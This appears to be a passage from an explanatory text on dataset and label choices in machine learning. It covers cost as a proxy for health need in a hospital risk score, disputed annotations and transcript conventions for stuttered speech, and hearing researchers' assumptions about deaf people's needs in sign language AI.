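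The difference arose because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Their overall average cost was still higher, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible causes from earlier research, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

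To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap in health. They replaced the White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the number of conditions each patient actually had, which a real model would have to predict. The 46.5 per cent therefore shows the size of the disparity, but it isn't a forecast of what a better label would achieve.

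Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 per cent.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, changing only the target variable: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows how much of each outcome came from the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

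| Target variable | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last, while the other columns changed much less. A team that compared the models only on avoidable costs would have seen 18.7 per cent for the total-cost model and 18.2 per cent for the chronic-conditions model, and might have thought the choice hardly mattered.

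The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced only the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The difference fell to 7,758, an 84 per cent reduction.

In a re-audit titled *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined which patients the cost label affects. They used 48,784 synthetic patient records, each covering one year, which the original team had generated from the private data. Their method sorts the records into "pockets" of patients whose features predict illness in similar ways, then compares the predicted and actual number of chronic conditions in each pocket. For the commercial score, they first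 converted it into a predicted number of conditions.

On average, the converted score was almost exactly right, at 1.35 predicted conditions against 1.36 observed. But it was 0.78 conditions too low in a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data, and too high in the four healthier groups. This disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. The group with scores that were too low held 49 per cent of Black patients' records, compared with 33 per cent of White patients' records. Within that group, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than it did White patients' conditions.

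Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their label. Predicting the number of conditions instead of cost narrowed the overall gap between Black and White patients by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The model trained on cost also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a comparison by race would have missed. The model trained on the number of conditions showed no such difference. These figures describe the synthetic records and may not hold exactly for the original patients, but they agree with the 2019 findings on race.

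### Extra predictors

Designers who are stuck with a proxy label may hope to compensate by giving the model more information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that this can make the predictions of the true outcome worse. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, Z the extra predictor and X the predictors already in the model. If the model's prediction changes linearly with Z, the designer should leave Z out when

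$$\operatorname{sign}\,\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X) = -\operatorname{sign}\,\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)$$

Among people alike in every other predictor, the predictor Z goes up with the true outcome and down with the proxy, or the reverse.

Distance from a clinic could have this effect. If two patients have the same recorded diagnoses but one lives far from any clinic, the distant patient probably has more undiagnosed illness, and so more need, but will make fewer visits and cost less. A model that includes distance will correctly forecast lower costs for this patient. If the hospital uses that forecast as a measure of need, including distance will have lowered its estimate of the patient's need when it should have raised it.

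Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the synthetic care-management data. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and one with 128 that used only current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. They then counted how many of each model's highest-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients. Because the comparison removed past costs and demographic details together, it doesn't show which of them caused the larger model's worse results.

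More information does help when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random error unrelated to the predictors. To find out which case applies, a designer needs to know something about the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a small subset of people, even if the subset is too small to train a model.

### When past decisions shape the labels

Using cost as a proxy for need is an example of what Guerdan, Wu and colleagues call outcome measurement error, a systematic difference between the outcome people care about and the one recorded. In their framework, it is one of five sources of "target variable bias" and can affect any task with a proxy label. The other four arise when the decision a model is meant to inform also affects the outcome.

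Intervention effects occur when past help changes later outcomes. Suppose a hospital enrolled a very ill woman in its programme last year and the extra care kept her out of hospital. Her record now shows a good outcome, so a model trained on it without accounting for the programme will rate patients like her as low risk. Obermeyer and colleagues had to rule out a large effect of this kind before they could use later health records to judge the score.

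Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for people who received a particular decision. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Selection bias makes the problem worse when past decisions favoured some kinds of people over others. If the lender rejected nearly everyone from one district, the data will contain few outcomes from that district, and a model may perform badly there. The abandoned coeliac project had both problems, since only patients who already looked ill had test results.

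Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influences both the decision and the outcome. A doctor may treat one patient and not another because of a test result that the model never receives. Comparing the two patients' records would then mix the effect of the treatment with the effect of whatever the test measured.

A hospital could replace its cost label with a perfect measure of health and still face these last four problems. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues therefore advise designers to separate measurement from prediction, first stating how the recorded data relate to the construct and then training a model to predict the resulting measure. Designers can test the prediction on held-out data, but they need other evidence for the measurement. For example, they can train a model on one outcome and check it against several others, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs and chronic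 conditions, or work out how wrong the label would have to be before a conclusion changed.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test for a narrower problem, in which a model in effect predicts something it shouldn't. The test checks whether the model predicts a permitted outcome, such as an applicant's later grades, better than an impermissible one, such as the applicant's race. In an admissions example, the test established this for gender but could not establish it for race. But passing the test does not show that the permitted outcome was a good choice. If a hospital accepts cost as the permitted outcome, a model that predicts cost much better than it predicts race will pass, even if it ranks patients by their access to care as well as their need.

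### Clients who want to predict cost

Some organisations want to predict cost itself. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs a forecast of the actual bills, including the effects of unequal access. For this purpose cost is the target rather than a proxy, and a model of need would produce the wrong budget. The Society of Actuaries used the accuracy of cost predictions to compare ten widely used algorithms, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

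The argument for predicting total cost is weaker when the prediction is used to choose patients. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice was reasonable, because care-management programmes aim partly to reduce costs and the most expensive patients could plausibly benefit most. But they also report that these programmes save money mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to very expensive care, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A client who wants those savings should care most about avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs captured 21.5 per cent of them in its top group, compared with 18.7 per cent for the model trained on total costs, so total cost was not the best target even for a client interested only in savings. The avoidable-cost model also selected more Black patients.

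The algorithm's stated goal was also to identify patients with complex health needs, so hospitals had reason to treat the score as a measure of need. A cost forecast that only informs a budget may create no mismatch for patients. But when a hospital uses the same forecast to decide who gets a nurse, patients who need care but generate low bills are less likely to get one, regardless of what the client intended to buy.

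### Health labels that depend on diagnosis

A count of chronic conditions has a weakness similar to cost. A condition enters the medical record only after someone diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances of a diagnosis. Suppose doctors have diagnosed every condition in group A but only 90 per cent of those in group B. Patients in group B then need about 1.11 times as many conditions as those in group A to reach the same threshold (1/0.9). This is much better than 1.43, but still unequal. In the hospital's data, Black patients averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and White patients 4.94, although the Black patients were sicker, which gives some reason for concern.

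If doctors missed more conditions in Black patients, the true difference in health at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8, which strengthens the case against the cost label. But missed diagnoses also weaken the evidence that a health label solves the problem, because the 84 per cent reduction and the small remaining gap in the re-audit both rely on recorded conditions. A model trained and tested on the same incomplete diagnoses could look fair while missing the same illnesses. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that an audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome, and that their own audit worked only because the data contained a better outcome than cost.

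Laboratory results provide a partial check, since a blood sugar reading can reveal diabetes that no doctor has diagnosed. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker on these measures too than White patients with the same risk score. But someone has to order the test, so the results are likely to miss people who rarely see a doctor.

Even a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients benefit most from extra care. Some of the sickest patients may have conditions that extra care can't improve, although health systems assume that the sickest benefit most. To test that assumption, a hospital would have to compare outcomes for similar patients with and without the extra care.

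Designers can measure some constructs by asking patients. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of radiologists' grades of the damage visible in the joint. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite the study, along with the work on care management, as evidence that training on the true outcome can reduce racial inequalities in prediction and increase accuracy.

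Whether the radiologist's grade or the patient's pain score is the proxy depends on the purpose. A researcher tracking joint wear may prefer the grade, but a patient who wants relief needs the doctor to know about the pain. Pain scores are hard to compare between patients because two people may use the same scale differently, and an X-ray can't show whose score is right.

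## Whose judgement counts as the correct answer

A radiologist's grade and a patient's pain score are both human judgements, and a designer who trains a model on one of them chooses whose judgement it will learn. Designers make the same choice whenever people supply the labels, but they often don't notice because they treat annotators as interchangeable. In speech technology for people who stutter, for example, researchers who stutter have relabelled part of a widely used dataset, and the people with a stake in the technology disagree about what a transcript should show when someone repeats a word.

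### How several opinions become one label

Before taking the majority answer as ground truth, the designer usually writes guidelines that define each label and give examples. Several annotators then label each item separately, and the designer measures how often they agree. If they agree too rarely, the designer can rewrite the guidelines or train the annotators further.

Raw agreement is misleading when a label is rare, because annotators who seldom use it will agree on most items anyway. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for groups of annotators, corrects for this:

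$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the share of pairs of judgements on the same item that match, and P_e is the share that would match if annotators assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. As with the pothole grades, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose three annotators listen to short clips for prolongations, or stretched-out sounds, and each answers yes 20 per cent of the time. If they answered at random, two of them would both say yes to 4 per cent of clips and both say no to 64 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.68. If their answers match 71.5 per cent of the time, kappa is only about 0.11. When one annotator hears a prolongation, a second confirms it 29 per cent of the time.

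A high kappa shows that annotators apply the guidelines consistently, though Harvey and colleagues warn that they may share a misunderstanding. A low kappa can result from careless work, vague guidelines or recordings that people hear differently.

Training annotators can raise their agreement score. For *KSoF* (2022), a dataset of German speech from people in stuttering therapy, the team held a meeting about clips with low agreement. Agreement on prolongations rose from very poor in a test round to moderate in the main one. Such a meeting can raise kappa by clearing up misunderstandings or just by settling on a convention.

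### Relabelling Sep-28k

*SEP-28k* (Lea, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) contains 28,177 three-second clips from podcasts in which people who stutter mostly talk with one another. It has five labels for disfluencies, or breaks in the flow of speech: blocks (gasps or stuttered pauses), prolongations (stretched sounds, as in "mmmommy"), sound repetitions ("pr-pr-prepared"), word or phrase repetitions ("I made made dinner") and interjections such as "um". At least three people labelled each clip after training with written descriptions and sample recordings. They were not clinicians, and the paper does not report whether any of them stuttered.

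Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.62 for word repetitions but only 0.25 for blocks and 0.11 for prolongations. Lea and colleagues warn that results for blocks are more speculative, because clinicians often identify a block by watching the speaker struggle for air, which an audio recording doesn't show.

A model can still reproduce a majority vote quite well even when the annotators often disagreed. The paper's improved model had an F1 score of 68.5 on prolongations and 60.4 on word repetitions, although annotators had agreed far more about word repetitions. F1 combines the share of the model's detections that match the labels with the share of labelled events that the model finds. F1 and kappa, the measure of annotator agreement, are on different scales, but the order of the two categories is reversed between them.

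In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025), who both stutter, set out to test Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on stuttered speech. The Sep-28k dataset has no transcripts, so Sridhar transcribed a sample of its clips and, while doing so, found many labels that seemed wrong. He changed the labels of 653 clips, about a quarter of the final sample of 2,621. The sample's original labels should have been unusually reliable, because the researchers had favoured clips on which the original annotators were unanimous.

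*Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) compared the two sets of labels. The table combines the paper's counts with the original kappa values. The last column is calculated from those counts and Sridhar and Wu's totals for each label.

| Label | Kappa in Sep-28k | Labels Sridhar removed | Labels he added | Share of original labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word repetition | 0.62 | 88 | 55 | 18% |
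| Interjection | 0.57 | 193 | 85 | 24% |
| Sound repetition | 0.40 | 119 | 110 | 23% |
| Block | 0.25 | 251 | 67 | 43% |
| Prolongation | 0.11 | 288 | 35 | 44% |

Sridhar most often rejected the labels for blocks and prolongations, which had the lowest kappa, so low agreement was a useful warning. But he also rejected nearly a fifth of the word repetition labels, which had the highest kappa.

Most of Sridhar's changes to the original annotations removed a stuttering label from speech he heard as fluent. A drawn-out "ummmm" may be a stutter, or the speaker may be thinking. Sridhar and Wu tell the two apart by listening for a strained voice, a change in breathing or a change of pace. In an interview with Tang and colleagues, Sridhar said the original annotators had followed "a rigid playbook" in which every "um" counted as an interjection and every pause as a block.

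Sep-28k's designers defined interjections to include filler words in general, so an annotator who marked an "um" said while thinking had followed the instructions correctly. Sridhar narrowed the rule to filler words that are part of a stutter. His rule is better for someone who wants to count stutters, but under the original definition, more careful annotators would have marked more of these other filler words.

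The case for treating his labels as the truth has limits. One person made the changes, so there is no agreement score for them, and even people who know stuttering well disagree with one another. Rong Gong, who stutters and has trained annotators for a Mandarin dataset, told Tang and colleagues that labels could be consistent in roughly 80 per cent of cases but never in all. When two speech-language pathologists, one of whom stutters, labelled the same recording, one heard a prolonged sound in "working" and the other the plain word. The three-second clips make labelling harder for everyone, because it can be impossible to tell "um" from "I'm" without the rest of the sentence.

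Clinicians are another possible authority. In *Lost in Transcription*, Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) had speech-language pathologists with expertise in stuttering correct the transcripts of FluencyBank, an older collection of recordings. But sometimes only the speaker knows. Sridhar said that when he hides a stutter, he can feel a small catch that nobody else would notice. Even expert listeners could not label that moment from the recording, and nobody asked the podcast speakers about such moments.

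### Two correct transcripts of one sentence

People can agree on what a speaker said and still disagree about what to write down. A verbatim transcript keeps repetitions and fillers, while an intended transcript, which some papers call semantic, omits them and gives the message the speaker meant to convey.

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is word error rate, which counts the changes needed to turn a reference transcript into the system's output:

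$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + I + D}{N}$$

S, I and D are the numbers of words substituted, inserted and deleted, and N is the number of words in the reference. Suppose a person who stutters says "I I I won".

| System's output | Against the intended reference, "I won" | Against the verbatim reference, "I I I won" |
|---|---|---|
| "I I I won" | 2 insertions ÷ 2 words = 100% | 0% |
| "I won" | 0% | 2 deletions ÷ 4 words = 50% |

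Each output is perfect by one standard and poor by the other. The penalties differ because the intended reference is shorter, so each extra word adds more to the penalty. An output with one more "I" would score 150 per cent against the intended reference.

The effect is also large enough to matter on ordinary speech. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, scored Whisper on TED-LIUM, a benchmark of recorded talks. Its error rate was 5.7 per cent against one reference and 7.3 per cent against another, although it missed 3.8 per cent of meaningful words in both cases. On AMI, a benchmark of meetings, about 60 per cent of the reported error came from differences in style.

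Changing the reference can also change which system performs best. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services on recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Whisper did better than Amazon's service when the researchers left the transcripts almost as spoken, but worse when they removed fillers, fragments and repetitions from both the output and the reference.

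For stuttered speech, the choice of reference transcript affects what counts as progress. Sridhar and Wu compared two versions of Whisper, large-v2 from 2022 and large-v3 from 2023. On stuttered clips, error fell from 48.9 per cent with the older version to 42.0 per cent with the newer one when measured against transcripts of what speakers intended to say, but only from 43.5 to 41.4 per cent against verbatim transcripts. The newer version was worse at writing repeated words verbatim, and wrote "so just" where the older one wrote "So, j-j-j-j-j-just". A developer who wants clean text would call that an improvement, but Sridhar and Wu call the loss of repeated words a regression.

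Other errors are wrong by both standards. The older version invented words in 14 per cent of the stuttered clips, and the newer one in 2.9 per cent. When a speaker repeated a sound in the word "earth", the newer version wrote "oink" six times. Fixing such errors doesn't require deciding what a transcript is for.

Designers have often decided what counts as correct without asking the speakers. *Analysis and Tuning of a Voice Assistant System for Dysfluent Speech* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studied 18 people who stutter as they gave commands to an Apple voice assistant. The researchers told annotators to write what the speaker meant to say, and used those transcripts as the ground truth. The error rate was 19.29 per cent, compared with 5.65 per cent for fluent speakers, and most of the errors were inserted words.

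The intended reference suited that task because the assistant has to work out a command, and the annotators knew which command each speaker had planned to give. In open conversation, an annotator has to guess what the speaker meant to say. Lea and colleagues point out in the Sep-28k paper that people also repeat words for emphasis, so an annotator who deletes every repetition will sometimes delete part of the message.

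### Research priorities and what people asked for

In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison in this field between research and what users want. They found 680 papers on stuttered speech published between 2010 and October 2025, and kept the 228 that dealt substantially with machine learning or speech technology. They also surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists, the clinicians who assess and treat stuttering.

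Of the 228 papers, 170 covered identifying stuttering in recordings, 96 of them exclusively. Most treated the task as classification, in which a system takes a short clip and outputs whether it contains a stutter or which type it contains. Toyin and colleagues reserve the word "detection" for systems that also find where each stutter starts and ends. Of the 72 papers with "detection" in their titles, 6 met that definition.

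The definition is stricter than the one many researchers use, and a system that classifies successive three-second clips does give a rough location. The difference still matters to users. Both groups in the survey saw value in a tool that detects whether a recording contains stuttering, but gave slightly higher ratings to one that also marks when it occurs. Among those with a clear preference, about 65 per cent of the people who stutter and 80 per cent of the pathologists chose the more detailed tool. People who stutter wanted to see which words and situations gave them the most trouble, and pathologists wanted to track patients over time.

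The available labels probably help explain the shortage. The full title of the Sep-28k paper describes a dataset for "stuttering event detection", but the dataset's labels apply to whole clips, so a team that trains on them has no start and end times to learn from. The *KSoF* team found labelling those times impractical for large amounts of data because it is slow and needs experienced therapists.

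People who stutter generally rated intended transcripts as more useful, because they wanted help with communicating and presenting themselves. Pathologists, however, favoured verbatim ones, because they need the disfluencies to assess a patient, document progress and plan therapy. About 59 per cent of the speech recognition papers aimed for intended transcripts, but very few said so explicitly or specified another kind. In about 7 per cent of the papers that dealt mainly with stuttered speech recognition, the reviewers could not tell which kind of transcript was the goal.

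Other mismatches concern how research gets done. Fewer than 20 per cent of the papers reported any collaboration with people who stutter or with clinicians, and most of that was help with collecting and preparing data. The pathologists wanted to be involved from the start, when researchers choose a problem. They also wanted to know why a system flags a particular moment, but few papers dealt with explanation. Many researchers have turned to synthetic stuttering, although the people surveyed were very willing to donate recordings of their speech.

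The survey is better evidence that the groups' purposes differ than of how common each preference is. Participants came through the professional networks and local communities of the pathologists who helped design it, so it may have missed people who avoid therapy or object to therapy's aims. Participants were unpaid and answered in English or Spanish. Most of those who stutter were aged 18 to 44 and rated their stuttering mild to moderate. The paper gives no percentages for the transcript preferences and uses only descriptive statistics, so the size of the difference is unknown. The researchers also chose the 228 papers by searching open-access publications, and 152 of those papers dealt with English.

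### Usefulness and erasure

Other evidence supports the preference for transcripts of intended speech. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter. Respondents wanted to use speech recognition but found that it often cut them off or produced text that did not represent what they meant. In the aphasia study, all six people who stated a preference chose the most heavily cleaned transcript and agreed that it came closest to what they had intended to say.

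Some researchers, several of whom stutter, see harm in the usual removal of disfluencies from transcripts. Tang and colleagues call it the "default erasure" of stuttering. Sridhar and Wu argue that verbatim transcripts give people who stutter control over how their speech is represented. *Towards Fair and Inclusive Speech Recognition for Stuttering* (Li and Wu, 2024) describes about 50 hours of Mandarin speech recorded by StammerTalk, a community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter. The community chose verbatim transcripts both for accuracy and to affirm that stuttering has a place in human speech.

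Li and Wu then used the recordings to test Whisper. In conversations with people who stutter severely, its character error rate was 19.5 per cent against intended transcripts and 31.3 per cent against verbatim ones. Most of the verbatim error came from characters Whisper left out. Li and Wu interpret these omissions as a possible sign of ableism in the model.

The objection to Whisper removing repetitions from stuttered speech doesn't depend on the developer's motive. The removal can't by itself show prejudice, since a developer might do it simply to make text readable. But if captions always leave out stuttering, readers will never see it in writing, and the software will edit the words of a speaker who wants to stutter openly.

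StammerTalk used "accurate" to mean faithful to the sound, while the people with aphasia used it to mean faithful to the message, so accuracy alone cannot decide which kind of transcript is correct. The samples also do not show what most people who stutter want, because Toyin and colleagues recruited through clinicians and StammerTalk is a community of people who organised around stuttering. The three papers that defend verbatim transcripts share an author, Shaomei Wu, so they are not fully independent.

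The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Survey respondents rated how useful each kind of transcript would be, while the complaint about erasure is mainly about defaults and who controls them. The same person could want clean text when she dictates an email and still object if meeting software rewrites her speech without asking. She might want a verbatim record for therapy but not want her employer to see it. Her preference would depend on who would read the transcript and why.

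### Keeping both transcripts

A dataset can include both verbatim and intended transcripts if both have legitimate uses. Toyin and colleagues recommend such parallel labels where feasible, and ask researchers to state which kind each system aims to produce. Annotators can record both in a single transcript. Tang and colleagues' guidelines, designed with people who stutter, put repeated material in brackets, so "I I I won" becomes "[I I] I won" with a code for the type of repetition. A program can delete the brackets and their contents to get the intended transcript, or delete only the symbols to get the verbatim one.

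Parallel labels also allow one model to serve both purposes. Wagner and colleagues trained a version of Whisper on paired transcripts of the same recordings, with a signal indicating which kind to produce. Without the signal, when between 15 and 85 per cent of the training examples were verbatim, the model sometimes wrote disfluencies and sometimes omitted them, and the user could not control which. With the signal, it reproduced disfluencies with an F1 of around 80 per cent whatever the mixture. When only a tenth of the examples were verbatim, the model without the signal scored 2 per cent. A dataset that mixes the two conventions without recording which one each transcript follows can therefore serve both groups badly.

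Several people in the aphasia study wanted to choose the type of transcript themselves. Most preferred clean text for everyday use, but some who were earlier in recovery or still in speech therapy were interested in a less edited version as a record of their progress.

Parallel labels take more work to produce and don't settle every decision. Annotators may have to replay a fast repetition many times to count the sounds, and may still disagree. Tang and colleagues recorded a case in which one annotator heard the first sound of "add" repeated, and another also heard the whole word repeated. Someone must also decide whether an "um" said while thinking belongs in the intended transcript. A product still needs a default setting, which many people will never change. A benchmark that reports a single score must pick one reference, and the simplest remedy is to publish both scores.

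Designers could treat the Sep-28k event labels similarly, keeping each annotator's answer and noting whether that person stutters. Researchers could then see whether people who stutter disagree with other listeners about a prolongation, or whether people within each group disagree. A majority label hides this because it is the same whether the vote was two to one or unanimous.

### When a system has to choose

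A dataset can keep two transcripts of the same speech, but a moderator has to either leave a comment up or take it down. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research that found labels for toxic content ambiguous and uncertain, much like labels for stuttering. With ableist speech, annotators' own experience may affect what they notice.

Suppose a stranger tells a wheelchair user online how brave she is to go out for dinner. Disabled annotators all consider the comment demeaning, and other annotators all consider it kind. If one annotator in five is disabled and a platform assigns three annotators at random, the chance that at least two of them are disabled, and that the majority label is "demeaning", is

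$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

or about 10 per cent. With five annotators it falls to about 6 per cent. Hiring more people from the same pool, a common remedy for noisy labels, makes it less likely that the label reflects the view of the people the comment is about. A model trained on these labels would learn to leave such comments up.

The platform could ask only disabled people to label comments about disability. In this invented case they all agree, so the majority label would change. Real groups disagree more, as the disputes over stuttering show, and some disabled readers might find the comment harmless or not want a platform to remove it on their behalf. The platform would still need a rule for how many objections are enough. It could also let individual users filter out comments that others choose to read.

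## Whose need counts, and who describes it

The right people can label comments that nobody needed labelled. Before a dataset has labels, someone describes the need it is meant to meet, often without having that need themselves. The best-documented case is sign language AI, where mostly hearing researchers decided what deaf people lacked and built tasks and datasets around that judgment.

### What a need is

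The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes David Wiggins's distinction between instrumental needs, which may serve any purpose, and categorical needs, which are for things people must have to avoid harm. An arsonist's need for a match is instrumental and gives nobody a reason to provide one. In Wiggins's account, a need matters morally when going without would be bad for the person, the need is hard to change, and hardly anything else would meet it. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, finds this account inadequate and defines need by how the expected quality of a person's life depends on having the thing. On either view, people can need something they have never asked for and want something they do not need.

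A designer can't observe need directly, so they have to infer it from what people say, what they do, or what a client will pay for. These can differ, as De Meulder (2025) illustrates in *Deaf in AI* with an imagined day in the life of a highly literate, well-off deaf person. At the doctor's, this person uses a speech-to-text app instead of an interpreter because it feels more discreet, although the app makes mistakes. Later they ask for a qualified interpreter at a court hearing about discrimination at work, but the court arranges AI translation to save money. An interview would record a preference for an interpreter in court. Data from the phone would suggest that the person is happy to use speech-to-text for important conversations, and sales figures would show demand for AI translation. The person needs to follow the hearing and make themselves understood.

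The encyclopedia also distinguishes needs from their satisfiers, the particular things that meet them. Everyone may need recreation, but one person gets it from music and another only from walking in the mountains. In the courtroom, an interpreter or accurate captions might satisfy the same need. A dataset's task usually commits the designer to one satisfier, so people who agree about the need can still disagree about the task.

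### An assumed need in sign language research

*Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers from 2021 to 2023 on systems that take signing as input. All five reviewers are deaf or hard of hearing. The main motivation given in 64 of the papers was communication barriers between deaf people and either hearing society or spoken-language resources.

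The reviewers accept that such barriers are central to deaf people's lives, but they object to how most of these papers describe the barriers. Many papers treat the problem as the lack of a shared language, when deaf and hearing people often share a written language that the deaf person can't hear spoken. Some deaf people do not sign, often because nobody gave them the chance to learn. Most deaf people have worked out ways of dealing with hearing people, and a new tool would at first only add to these.

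If the need is to get past a language barrier, the obvious task is to translate signing into a spoken language, usually in written form. The measure of success is then how well the hearing person understands. De Meulder gives the extreme example of gloves that turn signs into text or speech but not the hearing person's reply into signs. Few of the 101 papers studied signing for its own sake, for instance by predicting how closely a sign resembles what it means.

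A translation model also needs many hours of signing matched with text. Sign languages have no widely used written form, so developers have often turned to television, where an interpreter signs along with a programme that already has a script or subtitles. Desai and colleagues identified 43 public datasets. Sixteen used only deaf or hard-of-hearing contributors, 11 used a mixture, 3 used only interpreters, and 12 did not specify the contributors' qualifications. (The paper doesn't account for the remaining dataset.) Although only three datasets were interpreter-only, 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing, meaning whole sentences instead of single signs, used them.

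Most interpreters are hearing, and they sign under time pressure while listening to someone else. Earlier research found that deaf viewers had trouble understanding interpreters on some of the same broadcasts. A model trained on this signing may work less well for deaf people, who might then have to change how they sign to suit it. The paper introducing one of the datasets, drawn from BBC programmes, discusses this problem at length, but most papers that use these datasets do not mention it.

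The labels have a similar bias towards spoken language. Half of the papers relied on glosses, which are written words that stand for signs. One widely used dataset gives the same gloss, "present", to the sign for a gift and the sign for the current time. It also has separate labels for "dorm" and "dormitory", which are the same sign, so a model can recognise the sign and still get the label wrong. Other signs have no fixed gloss. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2026) reports that conventional vocabulary may make up less than 60 per cent of what people sign. Signers also point and depict things, for example by moving a flat hand through space to show a car parking. In an interview with Gallaudet University, Miako Villanueva argued that deaf signers involved in deaf communities should decide which label belongs to which sign.

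The review is good evidence of how researchers justified their work, but weaker evidence of why they chose their data. A paper's introduction may repeat earlier papers, and a shortage of recordings could have pushed teams towards television even if deaf people had set the task. Desai and colleagues attribute many of these choices to convenience. The assumed need probably also made the convenient data seem good enough, since a researcher who thinks of signing mainly as a way to get messages to hearing people has little reason to ask whose signing it is. Saki Imai, a sign language technology researcher, told Northeastern Global News (2026) that once a project is under way, many researchers concentrate on accuracy and forget to ask whether its purpose suits the community.

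Involving deaf people does not prevent every such problem. Two of the reviewers had worked on ASL Citizen, a dataset of American Sign Language (ASL) recorded by deaf and hard-of-hearing signers. Contributors copied a model signer's version of each sign instead of giving their own. This made the labels consistent but left out some of the variety in how people sign. The reviewers criticise the dataset for this omission.

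### The same translation for a different purpose

In August 2026 Google released a feature that lets deaf people sign to a phone wherever they would otherwise type. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026) credits the idea to Sam Sepah, a deaf employee. The task is still to turn ASL into English text, but here the assumed need is dictation, for people who want to search the web or write a message without typing in English. The company says its testers found signing faster and more natural than typing.

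The new purpose led the developers to work on one-handed signing, because people often sign with one hand while holding the phone in the other. They also dropped glosses and trained the model on more than 100,000 hours of signing in over 50 languages. In Google's own examples, the model still leaves out a bird's claws, which the signer had depicted, and misreads the fingerspelled word "prey" as "grey". Google and an advisory committee it set up with deaf organisations wrote a report on the feature's likely effects. In the announcement, Google mentions deaf partners in data collection but does not say how much of the training data shows interpreters.

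Glenn (2026) covered the tool's release under the headline *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'*. By December, press coverage had begun to describe its purpose differently. When Google extended the feature to more phones, Schenck (2026), in *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola phones*, told readers that their phone could be their "on-demand ASL interpreter" if they ever needed one. That describes a hearing person's need, and the feature would meet only part of it, because it does not sign the reply.

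### The argument that affected people should decide

If outsiders so often misdescribe a need, it seems natural to let the people who have it define the task. The argument has three premises:

1. Affected people know their own situation best.
2. A wrong task costs them the most.
3. The people who know the situation best and have the most to lose should decide.

Therefore, affected people's account of what they need should settle what the task is.

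Plenty of evidence supports the claim about knowledge. In *Nothing about us without us*, a survey by Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025), one respondent described city events that put interpreters on stage but reserved no seats for deaf people, many of whom sat too far away to see the interpreters. An official who counted interpreters would have recorded the events as accessible. The claim about the consequences of failure is also plausible. If a translation system fails, the researcher may lose a publication, but a deaf person who depends on it in court may lose the case.

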